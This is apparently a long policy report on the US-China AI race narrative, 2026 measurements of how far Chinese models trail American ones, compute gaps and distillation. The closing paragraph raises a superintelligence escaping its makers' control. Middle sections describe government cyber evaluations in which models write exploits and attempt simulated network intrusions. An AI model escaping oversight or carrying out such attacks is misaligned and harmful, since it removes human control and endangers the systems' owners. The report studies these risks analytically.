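Liu describes two networks with influence in Washington, one under Biden and one under Trump. She places CSET, RAND and Eric Schmidt's think tank in the Biden-era network. Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, funded CSET, RAND and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. It once gave OpenAI $30 million, and its founder joined Anthropic in 2025. Liu places Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and the investor Peter Thiel in the Trump-era network. Michael Kratsios, one of Trump's main technology officials, used to be a managing director at Scale AI, and Thiel put $15 million into JD Vance's Senate campaign.

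She also discloses that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) is the main funder of Transformer, which Hashim edits, and funds the Tarbell Center, where she is a resident journalist. The foundation has therefore funded both some of the institutions she criticises and some of the criticism. Amadori and one of his co-authors work for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence and has its own reasons to want people to stop racing. Anyone who discounts Scale AI's warnings because of its contracts should discount these claims somewhat too, though a campaign group has less money at stake than a contractor.

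### A useful story can still be true

A firm that sells burglar alarms benefits from talking about burglary, but burglaries do happen. When someone stands to gain from a claim, that is a good reason to check it, but deciding whether it is true takes other evidence.

Biden's senior officials seem to have sincerely believed the race narrative. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation they had with these officials came back to China, and people who used the story only as a public pitch would have had less reason to dwell on it in private. Aschenbrenner's sincerity is harder to judge. His investment firm reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mainly invested in energy, chips and data centres. Somebody who believed his own forecast would invest there, but he also profits when others believe it. Rendall and colleagues think that some promoters of the race narrative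 probably believe it while others may be inflating the threat on purpose. That seems right, though outsiders can rarely tell which promoters are sincere.

The race narrative combines several claims. There is much better evidence that China wants to lead in AI and has strong developers than that its government is racing to build superintelligence, or that the winner of such a race would dominate permanently.

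Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* accepts that the competition is real but disputes that the winner takes all. In 2025 the most popular model among users of the programming tool Cursor changed almost every month, and new Chinese models came within a few percent of the leading American models at about a tenth of the price. Lawfare adds that the competition has no finish line and that rivals quickly copy or distil each other's advances. Both points describe the market so far. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can answer that the leader might then keep its best model inside the company, where rivals can't query it. The acceleration of AI research in 2026 strengthens that answer.

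Hawks also have an argument that doesn't depend on any company's honesty. NIPP (2026), an American think tank on security policy, argues that China knows it is behind in models and hardware, so it would benefit from slowing everyone else down while it speeds up. NIPP says American courts would make American firms obey a treaty, but the Party would prevent its enforcement in China, much as Germany evaded the Treaty of Versailles. Whether inspectors could catch such cheating is a real question that the think tank's funding can't settle.

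### What the public makes of it

There is surprisingly little experimental evidence on how race stories affect people's opinions. The best-known experiment is in *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019), a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. The Center for the Governance of AI's chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the experiment.

All the participants read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning in which the US and China were investing billions in military systems. A control group read nothing more. The other three groups each read an extra message:

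- the US should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a national security official;
- an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk;
- people should use AI for the good of all humanity, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking.

Everyone then rated two statements. One was that the US should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the US should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

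On average, people weakly agreed with both the statement on military investment and the one on cooperation. The call to stay ahead of China barely changed their answers. Only the warning about war had a clear effect, reducing agreement with the statement on military investment by 27%. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that anyone who wants to warn the public about an arms race has to explain the trade-off between arming and cooperating, because many people see no conflict between the two.

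The experiment is weaker evidence about the race narrative than it seems. The control group also read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment compares different messages about a race and can't measure the effect of the race idea itself. It was also about weapons rather than superintelligence. Participants answered right after reading a few sentences, and years of news coverage might have a much larger effect or none at all.

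Polls are more plentiful, and their results depend heavily on the question:

- **A stated price.** In April 2026 the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about stricter regulation that might cost the US its lead over China. A majority still preferred the stricter rules, according to Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.
- **No stated price.** RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports a survey that asked people to rate the importance of US dominance in AI from 0 to 10. Men and older people gave higher ratings, and people who hadn't studied beyond high school gave lower ones. RAND took the results as broadly in line with the White House's talk of a race.
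- **The state of the race.** In June 2026, 43% of Americans considered it extremely or very important for the US to lead the world in AI, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). By three to one, they were more likely to call China the more advanced country than the US, though many weren't sure.

The first two results are compatible, since somebody can want the US to lead and still think safety matters more. A question's wording can also influence the answers. In an earlier poll reported by TIME, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach over moving as fast as possible. But the question said the careful approach would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which made caution sound like the tougher policy.

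Pew's last result is the most striking, because American companies had the best models at the time. In 2018 Zhang and Dafoe had already worried that media stories about China catching up might shape public opinion. Jeffrey Ding estimated at the time that China's AI capability was about half of America's. Race stories may well have contributed to the respondents' mistake, but so may Chinese electric cars or the shock of DeepSeek's R1, and a poll can't separate these causes.

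People can also worry about leadership without being hostile to China. In a May 2026 survey of 1,000 people by American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank critical of free trade, 59% thought that 25 years of close economic ties with China had been good for the US on balance.

There is much less evidence comparing Americans with people in China. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK preferred international regulation of AI to national regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. So the public is least keen on international rules in the two countries that would matter most to an agreement. The race narrative might be one reason, but people in any leading country might want to keep control of the technology at home.

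### Sputnik, the missile gap and the German bomb

The story of a race gets much of its force from comparisons with the Cold War. Soon after China's 2017 plan, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS placed a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that described a contest at least as consequential as the space race. In January 2025 the investor Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". But unlike the Soviet Union, which reached orbit first, DeepSeek had come close to matching something OpenAI had already done. The comparison is useful to people who want public money, because Congress responded to Sputnik by creating NASA and paying for science education.

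Sputnik also led to fears of a missile gap, the comparison that Lovely and Hannas used against the race narrative. American intelligence had expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, but it had only four. The fear came partly from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who had boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. A gap did open later. The US built about a thousand new missiles, the Soviet Union began a huge build-up after backing down in the Cuban missile crisis, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the US.

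The missile gap is more useful as a warning about misjudging China's intentions than about misjudging its capabilities. Soviet missiles were secret, whereas anyone can download a leading Chinese model, test it and see that it is good. Americans can't observe what the Politburo privately wants, so they are more likely to make a similar mistake about its intentions.

The fear of a German atomic bomb was more reasonable. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt about it. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission the year before, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the greatest living physicists, had stayed in Germany. But the German army concluded in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and its physicists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. In late 1944 American investigators in Strasbourg found papers that made this clear, but the Manhattan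 Project continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he learned that there was no German bomb. Almost all his colleagues stayed, and in August 1945 the US dropped two bombs on Japan.

Supporters of racing can fairly say that the US was right to start its atomic bomb project, because nobody in 1939 could rule out a German bomb and coming second might have been disastrous. Critics can say just as fairly that the project continued after the reason for it had gone. Neither lesson applies neatly to AI. Germany was at war and hid its work, while most Chinese laboratories publish theirs. The bomb also had no goals of its own, so its makers didn't have to worry about whether it would obey them.

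The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* argues that the Manhattan Project ended once the bomb existed, and that many of its scientists then campaigned for arms control, whereas the AI race has no end point, no coherent oversight and no enemy beyond commercial competitors. This is somewhat generous to the bomb's history, because the US went on building bombs and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. But the point about oversight is a good one, since the Manhattan Project answered to a single government and the American AI companies mostly answer to their investors.

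### Killer robots and older fears of Asia

Another familiar image is the killer robot, which turns a dispute about software into one about machines that choose whom to shoot. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a preregistered survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the US, about six military uses of AI that varied in how lethal they were and how much control people kept. The public did not oppose these uses on principle, and people who saw AI as beneficial were much more supportive. To the researchers' surprise, people who saw greater risks in AI were also somewhat more supportive. The survey found only a correlation, but these people may have wanted their own side to have anything so dangerous. If so, frightening people about AI could increase support for an arms race instead of reducing it.

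Some of the imagery dates from the late nineteenth century, when American and European writers warned of a "yellow peril", a mass of Asian people who would overwhelm the West. Fu Manchu, a Chinese master criminal who first appeared in British fiction before the First World War, added scientific genius to the threat. In *Yellow Techno-Peril*, Kerry McInerney argues that talk of an AI arms race draws on this tradition and on the idea of a clash of civilisations, and that most critics of the race narrative have paid little attention to its racial side.

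An essay by Arthur Herman, published by the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, shows how such imagery can mislead. He contrasts America's 67,000 scattered companies with a Chinese effort that is "centralized and regimented" and serves a single agenda, which includes redefining what it is to be human. But the leading Chinese firms compete with one another. A reader who pictures a regimented China will expect a secret national project and, if none is found, may take that as proof that the Party has hidden it well.

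Not every harsh description of China is a stereotype. The Party censors, spies on and imprisons its opponents, and many Chinese people have said so at great personal risk. A fair test for a stereotype is whether the claim is about what a people is like rather than what an institution does. The claim that Chinese engineers can only copy, or will obey any order, is a stereotype by this test, while a warning about Xinjiang's surveillance system is not. R1 is good evidence that Chinese engineers can do more than copy.

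Americans had a similar fear of Japan in the 1980s. In 1982 the Japanese government launched its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason. American commentators warned that Japan would dominate computing, and the Pentagon started its own research programme, which spent about a billion dollars over a decade. The Japanese project ended without achieving its main aims, and Japan never came to dominate computing. Like China's 2017 plan, the project was an official Asian programme with a target date, and many foreigners treated its goals as a forecast. But it relied on a method that didn't work, while Chinese developers use the same methods as the American leaders and get similar results.

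### How the story could make itself true

Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race could create one, and Liu ends her article with the same fear. If Chinese leaders regard AI as a tool for economic growth and then hear American officials say that the winner will rule the world, they may conclude that the United States intends to rule China. If they respond by giving one laboratory the country's best chips, Americans will cite this as proof that the race was real all along.

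Some testimony suggests that the process has begun. Xiao, writing from Tsinghua University, says in *Beyond the AI Race* that the language of a race is changing how policymakers, companies and the public in both countries understand their relationship. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant told one meeting that the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. These are first-hand accounts, but they come from people who favour cooperation, and neither shows that Beijing changed a policy.

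The effects of American rhetoric are also hard to separate from the effects of American policy. Hass and his guests discussed the incentive that Chinese policymakers now have to increase their efforts to make their own chips. Export controls would create that incentive even if no American had ever mentioned a race. Beijing also wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so some of what looks like a reaction would have happened anyway.

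To show that the story is self-fulfilling, we would therefore need evidence that Chinese leaders changed course soon after American rhetoric escalated, when no new chip ban or technical breakthrough could explain the change. They would also need to have given America's bid for dominance as their reason, in internal documents or speeches. If American officials stopped talking about winning and Beijing mobilised regardless, the story would probably not be the cause.

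So far, the evidence mostly suggests that American talk of a race has not had a strong effect on Chinese policy. Americans have been describing an AI race with China since 2017, and Beijing has neither pooled the country's chips in one project nor taken all the Nvidia chips it could get. But American officials have talked about racing to AGI only since late 2024, which is little time to redirect an economy. Chinese leaders' harder language in 2026 might be an early response to that talk, or to what the new models can do.

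The story of a race can also speed up American AI development without any response from China. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project that its backers justified by the need to stay competitive. OpenAI would have wanted those data centres anyway to keep up with Google and Anthropic, but it is easier to win a president's support by citing competition with China than with another American company.

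## 2026: how far behind Chinese developers are, and why

American models led throughout 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability, found that every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has come from the United States. Estimates of how far Chinese models lagged ranged from a couple of weeks to ten months, mostly because evaluators tested different things.

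### The year's measurements

In April, Stanford University's AI Index put the best Chinese model only 2.7% behind the best American one, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). That percentage is hard to convert into time, because the better of two models has almost no room to pull ahead when both answer nearly every question correctly.

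On 1 May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency, published its tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had examined (CAISI 2026). V4 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old.

CAISI treated the models like students sitting an exam, giving each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. A model's chance of solving a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then converted the abilities into a points scale, on which OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800. That gap means GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 has a 50% chance of solving.

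The gap varied a great deal from test to test:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 97% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, not public) | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, not public) | 79% | 46% |
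| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

DeepSeek's own report had put V4 level with American models that were only two months old. Both results can be true, because DeepSeek chose which tests to publish, while CAISI committed to a list of tests before it saw any scores. CAISI also used two tests whose questions weren't public, so developers could hardly have trained on them.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. CAISI's chart showed the gap widening, while an index from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis showed it roughly constant. But a researcher outside the US government, Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, also found that the kind of test mattered. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reported in June that he put Chinese models four to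 six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. He thought Chinese laboratories were teaching to the test, possibly without meaning to.

In July the UK AI Security Institute gave a lower estimate of four to seven months, for hacking alone. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

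Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, took this to mean that models nobody can control were catching up with models that companies can control. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which keeps its own weights private, but the UK institute drew much the same conclusion for people who defend computer systems. The institute was more cautious about the future. GLM-5.2 had matched models from February, but in April two American models had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had ever seen. Its results couldn't show how long open models would need to repeat those jumps.

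### The alarm over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at programming the visible parts of websites, in tests by the evaluator Arena. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, GPT-5.6 Sol was a week old and Fable 5 had been out for 37 days. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quoted a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI" by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

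A week after the release, the British and American institutes published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They asked K3 to write a working attack for each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, which is the most serious result an attacker can achieve. The best models did so for an average of 20 flaws. In the simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

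K3 was still a clear advance on GLM-5.2, which reached step 11. K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, so it could probably break into a small, badly defended company if someone gave it initial access. The institutes called their results preliminary because K3's overall hacking score came from one benchmark.

A model can be close to the frontier in web programming and far from it in hacking, so neither result shows the overall gap. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz estimated that K3 was at least four months behind and most likely six. He thought its basic training was further behind than the refinements Moonshot added afterwards, and that benchmarks overstated its ability. His assessment seems a better summary than Fedasiuk's because it takes account of the tests K3 did badly on.

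### The autumn figures

Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It also found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026. The more recent average suggests that the gap narrowed in early 2026, though the two averages cover different groups of models as well as different periods.

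In September, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones. It used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, where length means the time a human expert needs. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla also calculated that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends had continued, open models would have overtaken closed ones in about 11 months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, which may have influenced its analysis, but a bigger problem is that trends fitted to a few models can change with the next release.

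By late November the gap looked much wider. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* compared the leading models on Artificial Analysis' index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Every leading American laboratory had a model that scored higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Much of the apparent fall came from a change in the test. At the end of October, Artificial Analysis added real software engineering, scientific research, harder reasoning and more unpublished questions to its index. Qi Ruifeng, a Chinese AI entrepreneur writing on 凤凰网, pointed out that the same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world under the previous version and twelfth under the new one. Qi considered the change reasonable, since people increasingly want models that can do long, difficult work without help.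 The 18-point gap is therefore evidence of a weakness that earlier tests partly missed, not of a sudden collapse in November, and nobody can convert it directly into a number of months behind.

Epoch AI compared Z.ai's GLM 5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 and estimated a lag of six to seven months, which is probably the best single estimate for the autumn. The lag is smaller on familiar, public tests and larger on unpublished ones and on long tasks. This estimate covers only capability. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher, argues in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* that China leads wherever users need a strong model that they can run on their own machines without the developer's permission.

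### The backward gap and the forward gap

All these figures in months measure a backward gap, the age of the American model that the best Chinese one now matches. People who worry about an intelligence explosion need to know the forward gap, which is how long China will take to match today's best American model. The two gaps are equal only if both countries progress at the same steady speed.

Suppose both advance one unit a month and China is six units behind. The US then triples its pace, while China continues as before:

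| Months after the US speeds up | US level | Chinese level | Backward gap | Forward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 3 | 15 | 3 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 6 | 24 | 6 | 6 months | 18 months |
| 12 | 42 | 12 | 10 months | 30 months |

After six months, China has reached level 6, where the US was when it sped up. The backward gap is therefore still six months, although China now needs 18 months to reach level 24. The backward gap starts to grow only once Chinese models pass level 6, so anyone tracking only that gap would notice the American acceleration six months late.

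The forward gap is a forecast, so it can be badly wrong. The table's figure of 18 months holds only if China keeps advancing one unit a month. If Chinese developers copied the methods behind the American acceleration and advanced three units a month, they would cover the same 18 units in six months.

There is good evidence that the US has sped up. On 22 November, OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the loss barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved enormously up to GPT-6.2, and an unreleased model is better still. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than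 from 2022 to 2025.

This doesn't mean that AI in general is improving seven times faster. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI made most of its progress in later stages of training, which pretraining loss doesn't measure, so the earlier rate understates that progress. OpenAI also admits it tested the models on a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact.

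METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before is a better guide to overall capability, though the estimate ranges from 1.3 to three times. If the US doubled its pace in the example, the forward gap after half a year would be 12 months instead of 18. A six-month lead also means a larger difference in capability when progress is faster. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, a model six months ahead can handle tasks almost three times as long, compared with eight times as long if it doubles every two months.

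The usual comparisons go by release dates, which hides part of the American lead. American companies often keep their best models unreleased for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration METR measures is clear only when its chart includes Anthropic's internal models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead to account for unreleased models. The figure is one writer's guess, but raising the estimate is right.

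### Fewer chips, and weaker ones

Chinese developers trail mainly because they have much less compute. IFP, a Washington think tank cited by ChinaTalk, estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, compares the two countries as a whole and puts the ratio at nine to one. He expects the advantage to matter more as AI improves, because a company with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once.

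Individual data centres show a similar difference. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones do less work for the same electricity. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that a lack of advanced chips and memory holds China back, and that its supposed advantages in talent, electricity and data can't make up for it.

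The speed of the connections between chips also matters, because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and a slow connection leaves expensive chips idle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* earlier put Nvidia's connection at more than ten times the speed of the standard one that Huawei's Ascend 910C used. Huawei then built its own network, which reached a little under half of Nvidia's speed. That is rapid progress, although the common software for training AI still supported Nvidia's equipment better.

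Chinese companies also have less money for chips. The six leading ones together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, partly because it is hard to make money from models that anyone can download for free.

Many Chinese developers have therefore relied on American chips in other Asian countries. Renting these chips had long let them get around the export controls, but in the autumn of 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules for data centres that rent to Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Z.ai had delayed new models because it had lost access to advanced chips. Citing Bloomberg, it also reports that data centres in the region now had spare capacity. This suggests that the new rules had an effect within weeks.

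Smuggling is harder to measure, because successful smugglers leave no record. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. His testimony makes smuggling harder to deny, but it doesn't help estimate how many chips reach China.

DeepSeek has been moving its software from CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, to Huawei's equivalent so that it depends less on Nvidia. In December it said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. But those chips were answering users' questions, which is easier to spread over many separate machines than training a frontier model. This still helps with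 training indirectly, because it frees Nvidia chips for research.

### How distillation works

Such a large shortage of compute should have left Chinese developers more than six or seven months behind. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* explains one way they make up the difference. After training a language model to imitate text from the internet, American companies improve it through reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind DeepSeek's R1. They now use more than half of their compute for such methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024.

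This method is expensive, because a model that solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts needs about a hundred attempts to produce one good solution to learn from. A developer that distils can instead ask a stronger model for the solution and train its own model to imitate it. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples that its most powerful model had written, and the small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. DeepSeek owned both models, so this was legitimate, but the gain shows why a developer might want to do the same with somebody else's model.

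Anthropic says that Chinese companies have done this to its models on a growing scale. In February 2026 it reported about 16 million exchanges, some 13 million of them by MiniMax. In September it said that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. The largest campaign, Alibaba's, concentrated on software engineering and other long tasks. These figures come from a competitor, but Chinese models do measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT.

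On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use forbid customers to build competing models with it. Some Chinese researchers reply that American companies built their own models on text they took freely from the internet.

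### How much it explains

An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress came from distillation, and Webster says their models "are not excellent only because of distillation".

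IFP made the most detailed estimate that ChinaTalk discusses. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, it calculated that a 16-fold compute advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated that distillation halves that lead to 6.5 months, which is close to the lag Epoch AI observes. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, another Washington group, similarly thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

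The agreement with Epoch AI's figure is only weak support. If compute alone would put China 13 months behind and it is six or seven months behind, something else makes up about half a year, but the subtraction doesn't show what. IFP had little direct evidence on distillation, mainly experiments such as DeepSeek's. A follower also saves money by copying proven methods, hiring people who know them, and buying training data and practice problems that were much more expensive a few months earlier. ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting", after cyclists who ride close behind the leader to escape the wind. Some of the half year may also come from good Chinese engineering.

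China's own engineering probably can't explain all of it, because American companies can copy published Chinese methods and run many more experiments to find their own. The evidence best supports the view that following the leader contributes a lot, and that distillation is an important part of this, though nobody knows its exact share.

American companies are now trying to stop distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' detailed reasoning, which is especially useful for training, and look for suspicious patterns of use. Anthropic also charges for requests that its model refuses. It estimates that its measures have reduced the data distillers collect by 90–99%, at a possible cost of 5–7% of its revenue, but expects people to find ways around them. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data.

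Software engineering is particularly hard to protect. When a model works on a program, it edits files and runs tests on the customer's computer, so the customer sees what it did even without seeing its reasoning. A Chinese developer can keep the solutions that pass the tests and train on them. This work also matters most for an intelligence explosion, since AI research is largely programming.

### Can a follower overtake?

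Distillation gets less useful as the follower gets closer, because a student model learns little from a teacher that solves the same problems it does. Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never passes it.

Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, seems to agree. In July he told employees that ByteDance would not use distillation to improve its models, because distillation could close the gap with the leader but would hardly allow the company to surpass it. He accepted that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. ByteDance can afford to fall behind because it has plenty of income from other businesses, but a start-up that gave up distillation might not survive long enough to benefit.

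The water-skier comparison is too strict. A distilled model can keep learning on its own wherever a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, and it isn't limited to problems its teacher could solve. A Chinese company could therefore reach the frontier cheaply by copying, then use reinforcement learning to go further. It would then need as much compute as its rivals, or better ideas, and would no longer have the advantage of following. Researchers at Chinese laboratories also suspect that an AI that builds its own successors may require infrastructure that companies relying on distillation won't have.

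The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking. The public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking, so a developer training on their outputs would find fewer examples to imitate. Nobody has tested this explanation, and Moonshot may instead have given hacking a low priority.

Chinese developers themselves doubted that they would soon overtake the leading American companies. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would surpass OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Tang Jie of Z.ai warned that the gap might even be growing. Tang was more confident by June, when he replied to Elon Musk's prediction that China would match that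 month's frontier by early 2027 by saying it "won't take that long". But a Chinese model that matched June's frontier in December would still be six months behind, and further behind if American progress had sped up.

### If American companies slowed down

In the earlier calculation, an eight-month American lead disappeared after 16 months if American developers worked at half speed and Chinese developers kept their full pace. But if half of Chinese progress comes from following American work and slows down with it, Chinese developers would advance at three quarters of their old speed, and the lead would last 32 months. Nobody knows the true share, so tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, want researchers to separate what China could do alone from what it gets from the US. They are most interested in distillation,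 because it may contribute a great deal and the US could act to limit it.

How American companies slowed down would also matter. IFP's estimate gives a rough idea of how much of their lead they would lose by giving up compute. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. Giving up half of their compute would shorten their lead by about three months, and giving up three quarters would shorten it by six or seven, which is the whole of the measured gap. ChinaTalk expects such restrictions to use up only part of the lead, which seems right for moderate cuts but not for drastic ones.

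If American companies kept developing at full speed but released each model six months later, comparisons of released models would understate the American lead. If Chinese progress were unaffected, a measured lag of seven months would shrink to one, even though the unreleased American models would be as far ahead as before. But Chinese developers would have no new American models to distil during the extra six months, so even the measured gap might change little, according to ChinaTalk.

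The US lead could be shorter than these estimates if China pooled its compute and the US didn't, a case Parrack considers. If the US had nine times as much compute in total but four companies shared it equally, each would have only a little more than twice as much as a single Chinese project. By IFP's rule, that advantage would be worth about four months rather than 13. Parrack also considers a failure of the export controls, which would reduce the ratio of total US compute to total Chinese compute.

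A Chinese laboratory could also cancel the American advantage without any new chips if it found an algorithm that trained models with a sixteenth of the usual compute. The effect would last as long as the laboratory kept the method secret. Anson Ho of Epoch AI sees little reason to expect such discoveries from the companies with the fewest chips, because they can run fewer experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A Chinese breakthrough is still possible, and Chinese laboratories would have more reason to hide one if Beijing decided to restrict foreign access to their best models.

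Hidden progress could therefore make either country look weaker than it is. At present it probably makes the American lead look smaller than it is, because American companies hold back their models for longer. If Chinese companies began to do the same, outsiders would lose much of the evidence behind every estimate of the gap in months.

Chinese models released in autumn 2026 probably still benefited from answers collected from American models before the new defences against distillation, and from rented chips that have since become harder to get. Models released in 2027 will have less of both. If the gap then widens, researchers will struggle to tell how much of the change came from restricted distillation and how much from restricted access to chips, because the US tightened both restrictions in the same few months.

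## 2024 to 2026: how China treats the risk of losing control

A superintelligence built in China six months after an American one could still escape its makers' control. Lianhe Zaobao's *AI会否失控毁灭人类？*, drawing on the International AI Safety Report 2026, lists three things that determine the risk: what a system can do, whether it tends to act against people's wishes, and how much its surroundings let it do. Two superintelligences would be about equally capable, so if one country's were more likely to escape, the reason would be how developers had trained it and who was watching and able to stop it.

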